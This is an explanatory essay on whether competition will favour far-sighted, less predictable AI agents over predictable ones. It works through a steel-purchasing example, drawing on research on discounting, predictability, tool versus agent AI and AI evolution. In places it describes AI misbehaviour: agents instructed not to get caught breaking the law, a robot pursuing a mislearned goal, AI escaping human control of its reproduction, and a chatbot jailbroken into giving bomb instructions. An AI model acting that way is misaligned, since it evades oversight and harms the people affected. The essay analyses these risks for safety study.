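# Competitive pressure toward far-sighted, less predictable AI agents

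## What foresight and predictability mean in an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, such as placing orders, moving money, or writing and running programs. Agents differ in how far ahead they look before they act. An agent that weighs consequences months away may find better courses of action than one that looks only at the next step, but the people responsible for it often find it harder to predict what it will do. A firm or state that keeps its agents predictable may lose ground to a competitor that does not. If that happens often enough, far-sighted and less predictable agents become normal without anyone deciding they should.

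Suppose two manufacturers each buy a lot of steel through an AI agent. The cautious firm limits its agent to steps its purchasing staff can anticipate, such as reordering when stock falls below a set level and taking the cheapest of three quotes. The bold firm lets its agent plan a year ahead. In March, the bold firm's agent pays more than the market price for a small lot from a supplier the staff have never heard of. It may be building up a second source before prices rise in autumn, or it may have made a mistake, and the staff cannot tell which from the order alone. If the bold firm's steel turns out cheaper by December, the cautious firm may have little choice but to let its own agent plan further ahead.

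Foresight here means an agent's ability to anticipate the later consequences of its actions and use them to decide what to do. The bold firm has delegated foresight to its agent, and its staff neither anticipate the consequences themselves nor check the agent's predictions.

### The planning horizon

An agent's planning horizon is how many steps, or how much time, ahead its choices take into account. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards, has a standard way of setting it. The agent maximises a total, the return, in which every further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor:

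$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

$R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, and distant rewards count more as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses two toy problems to show how $\gamma$ changes an agent's choice. At the "jackpot" fork, the left branch pays 10 at once and the right branch pays 200 four steps later, which is worth $200\gamma^4$ to an agent at the fork. The two branches are worth the same when $\gamma$ is about 0.47. At the "hazard" fork, the left branch also pays 10, while the right branch pays nothing, then pays 50, then takes 50 away, which makes it worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$.

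| Discount factor | Left branch, either fork | Right branch, jackpot fork | Right branch, hazard fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.32 | 8.00 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 131.22 | 4.50 |

At the hazard fork, an agent with $\gamma$ at 0.2 takes the 10 because it gives little weight to the later 50. An agent with $\gamma$ at 0.9 also takes the 10, but because it gives weight to the loss that follows the 50. An observer who had seen them only at this fork would think they were the same agent, and would then mispredict one of them at the jackpot fork.

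Samiei and colleagues convert $\gamma$ into a length of time using $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective horizon. If the purchasing agents act once a day, a horizon of a week means a $\gamma$ of about 0.857, and a horizon of a year means about 0.9973. A saving 180 days away counts for about 61 per cent of its value with the yearly horizon, and for less than a trillionth with the weekly one. The weight on later rewards falls gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon, and other measures give shorter horizons. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* defines the horizon as the point beyond which half of the total weight remains, and puts it at about 10 to 20 steps for an agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.95.

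Planning further ahead does not always bring more reward. When Samiei and colleagues had agents collect 40 rewards scattered in two clusters over a grid, the best effective horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards were close together and about 32 when they were far apart. Horizons of 256 and 512 steps were also tested, but neither was best. These grids are much simpler than a steel market, but the results suggest that the value of extra foresight depends on how far away the rewards are.

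A high discount factor makes distant consequences count for more in an agent's decisions, but it does not make the agent able to work them out. An agent built on a large language model may have no single discount factor that its owner can look up. Its horizon then depends on its training, its instructions, and how long the firm lets it run.

### What people predict, and who is predicting

A purchasing manager who calls her agent predictable might mean that she can predict its actions (what it will order tomorrow), its outcomes (roughly what the year's steel will cost) or its limits (that it will never buy from a supplier under sanctions). An agent can easily be predictable in one of these ways but not another. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a novice playing chess against a strong program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but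 knows that it will not knock the board over.

Researchers who study robots working alongside people make finer distinctions. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) call a plan explicable if it is close to what an observer expects given the goal, predictable if its first steps leave little doubt about the rest, and legible if it reveals which of several goals the agent has. If a robot can reach a door by several equally short routes, each route is explicable, but an observer cannot predict which one the robot will take.

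All of this depends on the observer as much as on the agent. Chakraborti and colleagues note that almost all of the related work assumed an observer who reasons perfectly, and mention that one could model people who can plan only to a limited depth. Those people are the case that matters for foresight, because staff who look one week ahead will find some orders from an agent that looks a year ahead odd, however good the orders are.

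The observer may also be an opponent. Chakraborti and colleagues treat agents that hide their intentions as the reverse of the same problem. A firm wants its staff, but not its suppliers, to be able to predict its agent's orders. A supplier who learns that the cautious firm's agent reorders when stock falls to 200 tonnes can raise the price when it reaches 210. Owners have an advantage because they can read the agent's instructions and logs, but a simple rule is easy for both sides to learn.

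### Deep Blue and Vinge's principle

A chess computer is the standard example of an agent whose outcomes people can predict better than its actions. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reports IBM's figure that the computer evaluated roughly 200 million positions per second. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves because, as the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital explains in *Vingean uncertainty*, anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. People in the field call this Vinge's principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. He once tried to write a story about a person of superhuman intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that nobody could write such a story.

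Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would steer towards winning positions, because they had written the criterion by which it chose its moves. Arbital describes this as having less confidence about the exact moves but more about how the game will end. How far confidence about the ending is justified depends on the opponent. The programmers knew the machine's goal just as well in 1996, when it lost to Kasparov, winning one game out of six, as Scientific American recounts.

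Arbital also describes a hypothetical program, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an onlooker would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The onlooker therefore has the same expectations of both programs' moves. But a surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something better than the onlooker saw, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Kasparov may have faced both kinds of move from Deep Blue itself. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of the designers has said that a glitch in the first game stopped the computer from selecting a move it had analysed, so it played a random one, which Kasparov took for deep strategy. Boyd, of the University of Houston, cautions that nobody will ever fully know how the move affected Kasparov's play. Still, the case shows that an agent's owner can have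 information a rival lacks, since the designers could trace the move to a fault while Kasparov could see only the move itself.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's principle into a short proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as it, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Yampolskiy allows that statistical prediction can still beat chance. The principle does not apply to a game as simple and closed as noughts and crosses, where everyone can learn perfect play. It also concerns what people can foresee by their own thinking, so an owner with a second copy of Deep Blue could, in principle, still give it the same position and see what it does.

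In chess the uncertainty did no harm, because the programmers had written the goal themselves, it was the right goal, and nothing off the board was at stake. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on what they call the prediction problem, argue that this reassurance does not extend to systems that acquire their goals in training. Suppose engineers train a robot to find a red square in a maze, and it becomes good at it. When they release it into the world, it finds red paint and starts painting the ground, because it had learned to prefer red ground. To be sure that the robot had the right goal, the engineers would have had to predict its behaviour, but knowing the goal was supposed to make that prediction unnecessary.

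The bold firm's purchasing agent is closer to the robot than to Deep Blue. The firm wants a lower steel bill. The agent can lower it by buying well, but also by accepting poor grades, late deliveries or a contract that binds the firm for a decade.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and suspect that the prediction problem has no solution for highly intelligent systems. They argue that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will end before it has gone through it. If a simple procedure could predict whether such a system stays safe, the system could apply it to itself and know the outcome in advance, so there can be no such procedure. They admit that the premise about deliberation rests on intuition. The argument is also about certainty over how deliberation ends, and an owner can sometimes predict a limit on what an agent does without knowing what it will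 decide. If the bank refuses any payment above a million euros, the agent will not make one through that account, whatever it concludes.

### What a record of behaviour leaves open

Vinge's principle applies to agents that outthink the people watching them. An agent of modest ability can also be unpredictable, because its past behaviour does not show what it will do when conditions change.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how well an observer can predict an agent from its past behaviour alone. It makes the observer's task easier by assuming that the agent always takes the action it expects to score best, that the observer can see the score, and that the agent's beliefs about what each action does are exactly right in the familiar environment. The observer cannot see the agent's world model, its internal picture of what causes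 what. The paper calls an agent weakly predictable under new conditions if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one and so knows what the agent will do. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the excluded action is the dangerous one.

Bellot and colleagues use the running example of a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that blood pressure also influences. The system has learned exactly how patients respond to each treatment. A hospital now wants to use it on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The paper describes two world models that agree on every observation so far. In one, when blood pressure is fixed, treatment B works for four in five patients and treatment A for one in five. In the other, A works for four in five and B for two in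 five. A system with either model would have behaved identically until now, and the hospital could not tell which model its system has, however many more records it collected from the earlier patients.

The general results are somewhat less pessimistic than the example. If the observer knows exactly what the change does, the observer can sometimes use the record to rule out an action. This is easier when the new condition was already common in the old environment, and records from several environments narrow the range of possible actions further. If the observer and the agent know only that something has changed, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the record contains.

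These are worst-case results because they count every world model that fits the record, however strange. Designers who know something about the causes at work can discard many of those models. But the results also rest on generous assumptions. The uncertainty grew when Bellot and colleagues let the agent's beliefs be slightly wrong, and the observer could infer nothing when they let the agent pursue a learned proxy for the visible score, with no known link between the two.

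The steel buyers' agents might have a record of two years of orders at steady prices when a new tariff takes effect. The cautious firm knows that its agent reorders when stock falls below a set level, and that rule still applies under the tariff. The bold firm can't be sure what its agent's model contains about tariffs. A year-long plan is also more likely to run into such a change than one that ends within the week.

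### The predictability tax, and how the trade-off gets settled

The predictability tax is the performance, money or time that an owner gives up to keep an agent predictable. Chakraborti and colleagues cite a planner that produces suboptimal plans because they are easier to predict, and the tax is how far these fall short of the best plan. An owner who held the agent at the jackpot fork to a discount factor of 0.4 would give up 190, the difference between 10 and 200. The tax is zero when several routes to the door are equally short, since the robot can take the one that onlookers can foresee. Designs that keep plans understandable are meant to make such cases more common. If the cautious firm spends 10 million euros a year on steel that the bold firm gets for 9.5 million, and the agents' planning explains the whole gap, the cautious firm's tax is half a million euros a year. That figure leaves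 out any savings from predictability, such as those from bad orders that staff catch in time.

Suppose the cautious firm's directors weigh the half million against the risk of orders nobody understands, and decide to pay. They have settled the trade-off by choice, and they can reconsider it next year. Under selection, a design spreads because the firms that use it gain market share or because others copy them, whether or not anyone wanted that result. Suppose the two firms start with equal sales, and the bold firm's sales grow by 5 per cent a year while the cautious firm's stay flat. After twenty years the bold firm has about 73 per cent of their combined sales, and its kind of agent does most of the buying, even though the cautious firm's directors never changed their decision.

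Copying makes it harder to tell whether a firm chose to trade predictability for foresight or was pushed into it by competition. A director who adopts an agent that plans a year ahead because her rival has one is making a choice, but only for her own firm, and she takes the rival's prices as given. Nobody chooses how predictable the industry's agents will be. Competition has settled the trade-off for her if she would keep the predictable agent were her decision binding on every competitor, and gives it up only because her rivals are free to do otherwise.

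## The case that competition will decide

The director who copies her rival's agent expects it to earn her more than the one she has. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that she will usually be right. Gwern compares tool AI, which only informs or advises people, with agent AI, which acts toward a goal by itself, and concludes that agents have the advantage over tools because they get more done and also become more intelligent.

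Gwern was replying to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggested in 2011 that advanced AI should work like Google Maps. Google Maps shows the best route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky pointed out that most software calculates the best action in one step and uses the answer in another. Programmers can therefore keep the calculation and have the system explain its answer instead of carrying it out. A tool version of the bold firm's purchasing agent would draw up the same year-long plan, but a buyer would read it and place the orders herself.

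### Why an agent may beat a tool

The economic half of Gwern's argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a machine needs nine hours to prepare an order and a person needs one hour to check it. Dropping the check saves a tenth of the time. If a better machine prepares the order in one minute, the check takes 60 of the 61 minutes, and dropping it makes the process 61 times as fast. If people account for a fraction $h$ of the time a process takes, improving the machine can't make the process more than $1/h$ times as fast. Gwern's own example is a high-frequency trading firm where a human overseer causes half of the delay in each decision, so improving the algorithm can't more than double the speed of decisions.

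Plans that extend further into the future also take longer to check. A buyer can approve a routine reorder at a glance, but to approve an overpriced lot from an unknown supplier, she has to follow the agent's reasoning through to autumn. How much this delay matters depends on the industry. A trading firm may lose a deal if it is a millisecond late, while a manufacturer can usually wait until morning to order its steel.

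Human involvement may also make the decisions worse. Gwern's evidence comes from advanced chess, in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players left most of the play to the programs and picked among the moves they suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and people came to contribute mostly by preparing openings. Chess suits machines unusually well, since the rules never change and every game ends in a clear result. A firm needs much longer to find out whether its buyers improve the agent's plan or spoil it.

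Gwern offers a short proof of the claim about intelligence. An agent can do whatever a tool can do, because it can always refrain from acting and just report its answer. When acting helps, it does better. The best agent is therefore never worse than the best tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough to benefit from exploration. The proof covers only performance, not what an owner loses when she can no longer check each action beforehand.

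The more substantial point is that an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a steelmaker wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature at which a new alloy turns brittle, and knows only that it lies within a 100-degree range. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of 100 tests. A system that picks its own tests can try the middle of the range, discard half, and repeat, which takes seven. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind for a toy problem, where a system that chooses its data needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ examples to bring its error down to $\varepsilon$, while one that doesn't needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$.

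An agent can choose what to compute in much the same way. It can spend longer on the hard parts of a problem, pick the training examples it learns most from, and tune the design of its own network. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It began as a tool would, by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, and played at about a professional level. It then played against itself, tried positions absent from those records, and became superhuman.

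Gwern concedes that such methods are harder to build and can take far more computing power to train. Large language models complicate the claim further, because they gain much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how a tool learns. Acting may therefore add less to a system's intelligence than AlphaGo suggests. But a system trained this way won't necessarily stay a tool. Gwern notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents though it was trained only to predict text. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, adds that a tool asked for the best plan using its owner's resources would have to count itself among those resources, and the best plan might be to let the tool act.

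All of this concerns who acts, not how far ahead the system looks. A tool that draws up a year-long plan has far more foresight than an agent that reorders steel whenever stock falls to 200 tonnes. Gwern's proof also applies to foresight, because an agent that can plan a year ahead can still ignore everything beyond next week. In theory, then, extra foresight never hurts. In practice, an agent has to learn to use it, which takes resources. In the grid experiments by Samiei, Precup and Masset, neither of the two longest horizons was ever the best.

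### Selection without anyone choosing

Gwern expects agents to spread because people want what they deliver. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that agents could spread whether or not people like the result. He adopts three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. A population evolves by natural selection if its members differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

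Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet all three conditions. Agents can differ in their goals, world models and planning ability because firms and armies adapt them to different jobs. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify existing models, or at least reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Some systems spread faster because customers prefer them and competitors copy them. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. When users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer, Microsoft built its successor, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

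Genes play no part in this. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Let $z$ be a design's predictability and $w$ its number of successors, with bars for averages. The covariance term measures selection, and it is negative if more predictable designs tend to have fewer successors. The other term measures changes between a design and its successor, such as when a developer makes the next version of an agent easier to predict. If such changes raise predictability, the average falls only if selection lowers it by more.

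Hendrycks illustrates the process with a hypothetical company whose AI writes targeted adverts from detailed human descriptions. After a year without trouble, the company finds it more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on past successes and leave the rest to the AI. As such requests become more open-ended, companies also give their AIs access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. With each step, companies leave more of the planning ahead to AI, and those that hold back lose business to those that don't.

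The limits on an agent can loosen in the same way. In Hendrycks's story, some corporations replace the instruction not to break the law with an instruction not to get caught breaking it. An agent under the looser instruction has all the other agent's options and a few more, so it will tend to do better, for the same reason that Gwern's agent never does worse than a tool. But the corporation can no longer say beforehand what its agent will never do.

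Hendrycks also argues that selection will make AI agents selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own design at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. The case against predictable agents requires only the weaker claim that predictable designs spread more slowly than others.

Hendrycks also claims that competition has been eroding safety for decades. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, and it could play only chess. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, started with only the basic rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. The same algorithm also learned Go. Large language models pick up abilities that their developers did not plan or expect. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks observes that researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering"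 them, and he attributes this change to competition to build the most impressive models.

The history does show people giving up transparency for performance, but it is less clear that competition made them do it. A developer with no rivals might also have preferred a program that plays better and can learn more games. The main thing developers lost was confidence about what a program would never do. They could not predict Deep Blue's moves, but they knew it would never explain how to build a bomb.

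### How fast predictable designs lose ground

If predictable designs do spread more slowly, how long they last depends on how much more slowly. Let $P$ be the total sales of firms with predictable agents and $R$ the sales of all the rest. If $P$ grows $g$ a year more slowly than $R$, with continuous compounding, then

$$\frac{P(t)}{R(t)} = \frac{P(0)}{R(0)}\,e^{-gt}$$

The ratio $P/R$ of predictable designs to the rest halves every $\ln 2 / g$ years, however fast the whole market grows. In a fast-growing market, the cautious firms can increase their sales every year while their market share shrinks toward zero.

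| Growth gap per year | Years for the odds to halve | Years to fall from half the market to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 35 | 110 |
| 5 percentage points | 14 | 44 |
| 10 percentage points | 7 | 22 |
| 30 percentage points | 2.3 | 7 |

With a gap of 2 points, a director could keep her predictable agent throughout her career and still leave a healthy firm to her successor. In 35 years the technology would probably change enough to make the comparison meaningless. With a gap of 30 points, predictable agents would nearly disappear within a decade, and firms would have little time to find cheaper ways to keep them.

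The growth gap differs from the predictability tax because it depends on how the bold firm uses the money it saves. The cautious steel buyer's tax is half a million euros a year. Suppose each firm has 50 million euros of capital and the bold firm reinvests everything it saves. Its capital then grows one percentage point a year faster, and the cautious firm's odds take 69 years to halve. If the bold firm cuts its prices instead, the gap depends on how many customers switch. A great many may switch where all suppliers sell the same product, and very few may where customers sign long contracts.

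Far-sighted agents can spread much faster by firms copying each other than by the firms that use them outgrowing the rest. If a tenth of the firms that still have predictable agents switch each year, their number halves in under seven years, even if no firm grows faster than another. Directors copy what they believe works, so a few impressive results from a rival's agent could lead many firms to switch before anyone has established that foresight produced those results.

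### A growth model of tools and agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, estimates how much an economy would gain from agents. Tobias Sytsma wrote the study for RAND, an American research organisation. It compares a "Tool World", in which AI only helps people work, with an "Agent World", in which AI systems can replace workers and researchers and can multiply. Output in the two worlds follows two versions of a standard formula:

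$$Y_{\text{tool}} = K^{\alpha}(A L_H)^{1-\alpha} \qquad Y_{\text{agent}} = K^{\alpha}\left[A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\right]^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $K$ is physical capital, $A$ the level of technology, $L_H$ the number of human workers, $L_{AI}$ the number of AI agents, and $\omega$ the number of human workers that one agent is worth. The exponent $\alpha$, set at 0.35, is capital's share of output. In Tool World, AI affects output only through $A$, by making human researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI agents also do research on their own, and their number grows with investment in computing hardware. That growth can speed up at some point between 2026 and 2030, as cheaper computing lets agents build more agents.

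Nobody knows most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 its GDP was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raised that average a lot. The median gap, added to Tool World's 2 per cent growth, compounds over 20 years to a GDP about 1.7 times Tool World's, which is a better guide to a typical run.

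In about 2 per cent of the runs, Tool World grew faster, by roughly 0.1 points a year. Agents in those runs were inefficient and short of computing power. The best predictors of the growth gap were the number of agents a given amount of hardware can run and the share of GDP spent on such hardware.

The large gains came in economies where agents made up more than 90 per cent of the research workforce, and growth barely improved where they made up less than a quarter. If this is right, a country that admits agents cautiously, a few laboratories at a time, would take on some of the risk and get little of the growth. Sytsma warns that this gradual approach could leave a country behind permanently.

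If two economies were competing, the average gap would halve the tool economy's odds about every 18 years, and the median gap would halve them about every 27. But Sytsma models a single economy with no foreign rivals, so the study can show how tempting agents are, but not what happens when one country adopts them and another doesn't.

Several of the assumptions favour agents. Sytsma assumes that someone has solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), that workers who lose their jobs find other uses for their time without friction, and that each agent is worth at least one average worker. Tool World is slow by definition, because the number of humans limits both its workforce and its research, and Sytsma therefore calls the advantage of agents unsurprising. Tools in the model raise annual growth only 0.2 points above what it would be without AI, so more powerful tools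 would narrow the gap.

More important for the question of foresight, the model does not represent a planning horizon. Agent World grows faster because it has more workers, and they would add just as much to output if each of them followed a predictable checklist. The 3.8 points are an estimate of what autonomy is worth and do not directly measure what would be lost by keeping autonomous agents predictable.

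Sytsma also calculates how much Tool World's safety and other advantages would have to be worth for a single planner to prefer it anyway. The answer is about 1.2 times 2025 GDP for a highly risk-averse planner and about 2.8 times for one who is much less risk-averse. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar, given what a catastrophe could cost. But this planner decides for the whole economy. A country that gave up agents on its own would lose all of the growth and avoid only part of the danger, since other countries' agents could still cause the catastrophe.

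### Breeders and their customers

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks infers too much from Lewontin's conditions. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs differ, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think the important question is who controls reproduction. Nobody does in the wild, where selection is blind, but breeders pick the traits they want. So far AI developers are like breeders, because they decide which systems to build, change, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated animals aren't necessarily safe, since some breeders deliberately produce vicious dogs.

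But breeders also compete, so a developer that selects for obedience at the expense of performance may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the industry can end up with agents that no developer set out to breed. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this problem and respond with the history of aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about crashes, regulators set standards, and accidents damage an airline's reputation and bring legal claims. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power, which critics once expected competition to make more dangerous.

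These cases show that competition can push towards safety when buyers, courts and regulators reward it. They also show how much this requires, including failures that everyone can see, such as plane crashes, and investigators who can usually establish who was at fault. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that a breeder can act only on visible traits, but how an agent will behave in new conditions isn't visible in the way a crash is. The medical example from Bellot, Richens and Everitt showed that two systems with identical records can choose different treatments once something changes, so picking the agent with the best record doesn't ensure that a firm can predict what it will do.

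In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies to a related worry, that people will be able to judge AI systems only by their surface behaviour. He points out that breeders judged dogs this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That worked because a dog that bites usually does so early enough for the breeder to stop breeding from it. Breeding plants by outward traits could go wrong, and Boudry and Friederich mention that new potato varieties were often poisonous. An agent whose plans take a year to carry out gives its owner fewer chances to notice a bad trait, and other firms may copy the agent before the owner does notice.

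The breeding objection is also weaker against the case here than against Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich doubt that markets will select for selfishness and a hunger for dominance, which few customers want, but many customers do want foresight. The bold firm's directors choose an agent that plans a year ahead because it makes money, and they accept that their staff cannot follow its orders. They select agents deliberately, as breeders do, and the industry's agents still become harder to predict.

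Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could be a grave danger if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the three scientists accept that breeder-like control lowers the risk of catastrophe but think that a system could always escape it. The Hungarian research network HUN-REN reports that they want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry, who disagrees with them about much else, supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would keep AI systems domesticated, but it would not stop breeders from competing over how far ahead their agents plan.

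### What has to be true

Competition will settle the trade-off only if predictable agents stay at a disadvantage. Their long-run market share depends on the growth gap added up over all the years, so a gap that closes does limited damage. Suppose predictable agents start with half the market and grow 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest, but developers find ways to halve the gap every three years. Their share then falls towards 39 per cent but no further. If the gap stayed at 10 points, their share would fall to a tenth after 22 years. Gwern and Hendrycks both expect less predictable agents to keep their advantage. Gwern's reason is that the gap between agents and tools probably grows as tasks become harder and more valuable. But this forecast is about tools, and an autonomous agent with firm limits may give up much less than a tool does.

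The gains from foresight also have to increase a firm's market share, or at least lead other firms to imitate it. That won't happen if the bold firm pays out its savings as dividends, if customers can't easily switch, if a government keeps the cautious firm in business, or if one developer has the market to itself. Hendrycks describes a future in which a single well-meaning laboratory supplies nearly all advanced AI, so its researchers' intentions shape the agents everyone uses. He considers this highly improbable, but it shows that his argument depends on competition between developers as well as on good products. Gwern allows that law and the fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the adoption of agents in particular fields, but insists that "the pressure will always be there". Constant pressure can still be weak. If predictable agents' use grew 2 percentage points a year more slowly than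 their rivals', their share of the market would take more than a century to fall from half to a tenth.

Finally, there must be no common rule that holds all competitors to the same limits. Hendrycks says that global and economic coordination could prevent the competition and so stop natural selection, though he calls coordination on that scale unprecedented. Such a rule could work even if the limits still cost money. If every steel buyer must keep its agent to plans that its staff can check, they all pay more for steel, but none gains an advantage over the others. The rule must cover everyone who competes for the same customers. A national law would be enough for two manufacturers that compete only with each other at home, but it would put both at a disadvantage against a foreign competitor whose agent is free to plan as far ahead as it can.

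## The case that predictability pays

A firm that lets its agent plan as far ahead as it can may still lose to competitors, because it has to pay for checking the agent's plans and for the agent's mistakes. It may also get worse terms from suppliers than a firm that has committed its agent to a known rule. If these costs exceed what the extra foresight earns, the predictable agent is more profitable, and competition will favour it.

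### The price of checking and of mistakes

A firm usually answers for what its software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A steel buyer could hardly expect to escape a bad contract by blaming its agent. What the firm gains from an average order is therefore

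$$N = S - wt - qD$$

where $S$ is the saving on the steel, $w$ the hourly cost of a human buyer, $t$ the hours she spends reviewing the order, $q$ the chance that the order is bad and she misses it, and $D$ the damage a bad order does.

Suppose a buyer costs 90 euros an hour and a bad order costs 50,000 euros. The cautious firm's agent saves 400 euros per order. The buyer needs ten minutes to review each order, and one in 1,000 is bad and gets through. The bold firm's agent saves 600 euros per order, but the buyer needs two hours to follow its reasoning on each one, and one in 250 is bad and gets through.

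| Euros per order | Saving | Review | Expected damage | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious firm's agent | 400 | 15 | 50 | 335 |
| Bold firm's agent, two-hour review | 600 | 180 | 200 | 220 |
| Bold firm's agent, no review | 600 | 0 | 1,000 | −400 |
| Bold firm's agent, 20-minute review | 600 | 30 | 200 | 370 |

The bold firm's agent saves 50% more on steel, but the firm gains 115 euros less per order. The firm does much worse if it drops the review, as Gwern's argument about speed would imply it should, and one in 50 unreviewed orders is bad. The two-hour figure also assumes the buyer accepts every plan she reads. If she can use only one in three, she spends six hours reviewing plans for each order she places, which costs 540 euros.

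The ranking can easily reverse, as the last row shows. If software that tests and summarises the agent's reasoning cuts the review to 20 minutes without letting more bad orders through, the bold firm moves ahead. Any review time below about 43 minutes is enough for this. The cautious firm can use the same software, but it spends only 15 euros on each review, so it has little to save.

Checking may well become this quick. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out that verifying an answer is generally easier than finding it. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, for example, which took scientific revolutions to discover. But they also describe plans that have no short explanation. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has a good answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that,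 so the only full justification is an enormous tree of moves. If the bold firm's agent overpays for steel in March for a reason like that, no summary will get the review down to 20 minutes.

The example also assumes that the firm pays for all the damage. If others bore all of it, the bold firm would gain 420 euros per order and the cautious one 385. The cautious firm stays ahead only if firms bear at least about 23 per cent of the damage their agents do. In online comments posted as benedelman, Edelman says that he and his critics may differ mainly over how much of the harm falls on the agent's own user. His gut intuition is that using an AI with the wrong goals is like hiring an employee with the wrong goals or keeping shoddy accounts, which firms take costly steps to avoid. He admits that his critics would have a convincing case if it were more like emitting carbon dioxide, where emitters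 bear almost none of the harm. Poor steel and late deliveries fit his comparison with bad employees and shoddy accounts, but a plan that quietly ruins a small supplier fits it only if the supplier can sue.

Insurers could strengthen the case for predictable agents, because they charge more for losses they can't estimate. Given what Bellot, Richens and Everitt found about behavioural records, the bold firm's insurer would learn less than it wants to from two years of orders without a claim. If hundreds of customers use the same model, their agents may also all make the same mistake in the same week, and an insurer can't spread that risk across them. But a firm whose agent earns enough from its foresight will pay the higher premium and keep the agent.

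### The value of a known rule

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its freedom, provided the other side knows it has done so. One way is to send an agent with instructions that nobody can change in time. Suppose a supplier will sell steel for anything above 500 euros a tonne, and the cautious firm would pay up to 600. If the supplier knows that the firm's agent can't pay more than 520, it must accept 520 or lose the sale. The bold firm's agent may accept any deal that is profitable in the long run, so a supplier who knows this can hold out for 590.

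Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out how this affects competition between firms. In their model, owners first announce how they will reward their managers, and the managers then compete. An owner can reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue. With price $p$, unit cost $c$, output $q$ and a weight $\alpha$ on profit, the manager maximises

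$$\alpha(p-c)q + (1-\alpha)pq = (p-\alpha c)q$$

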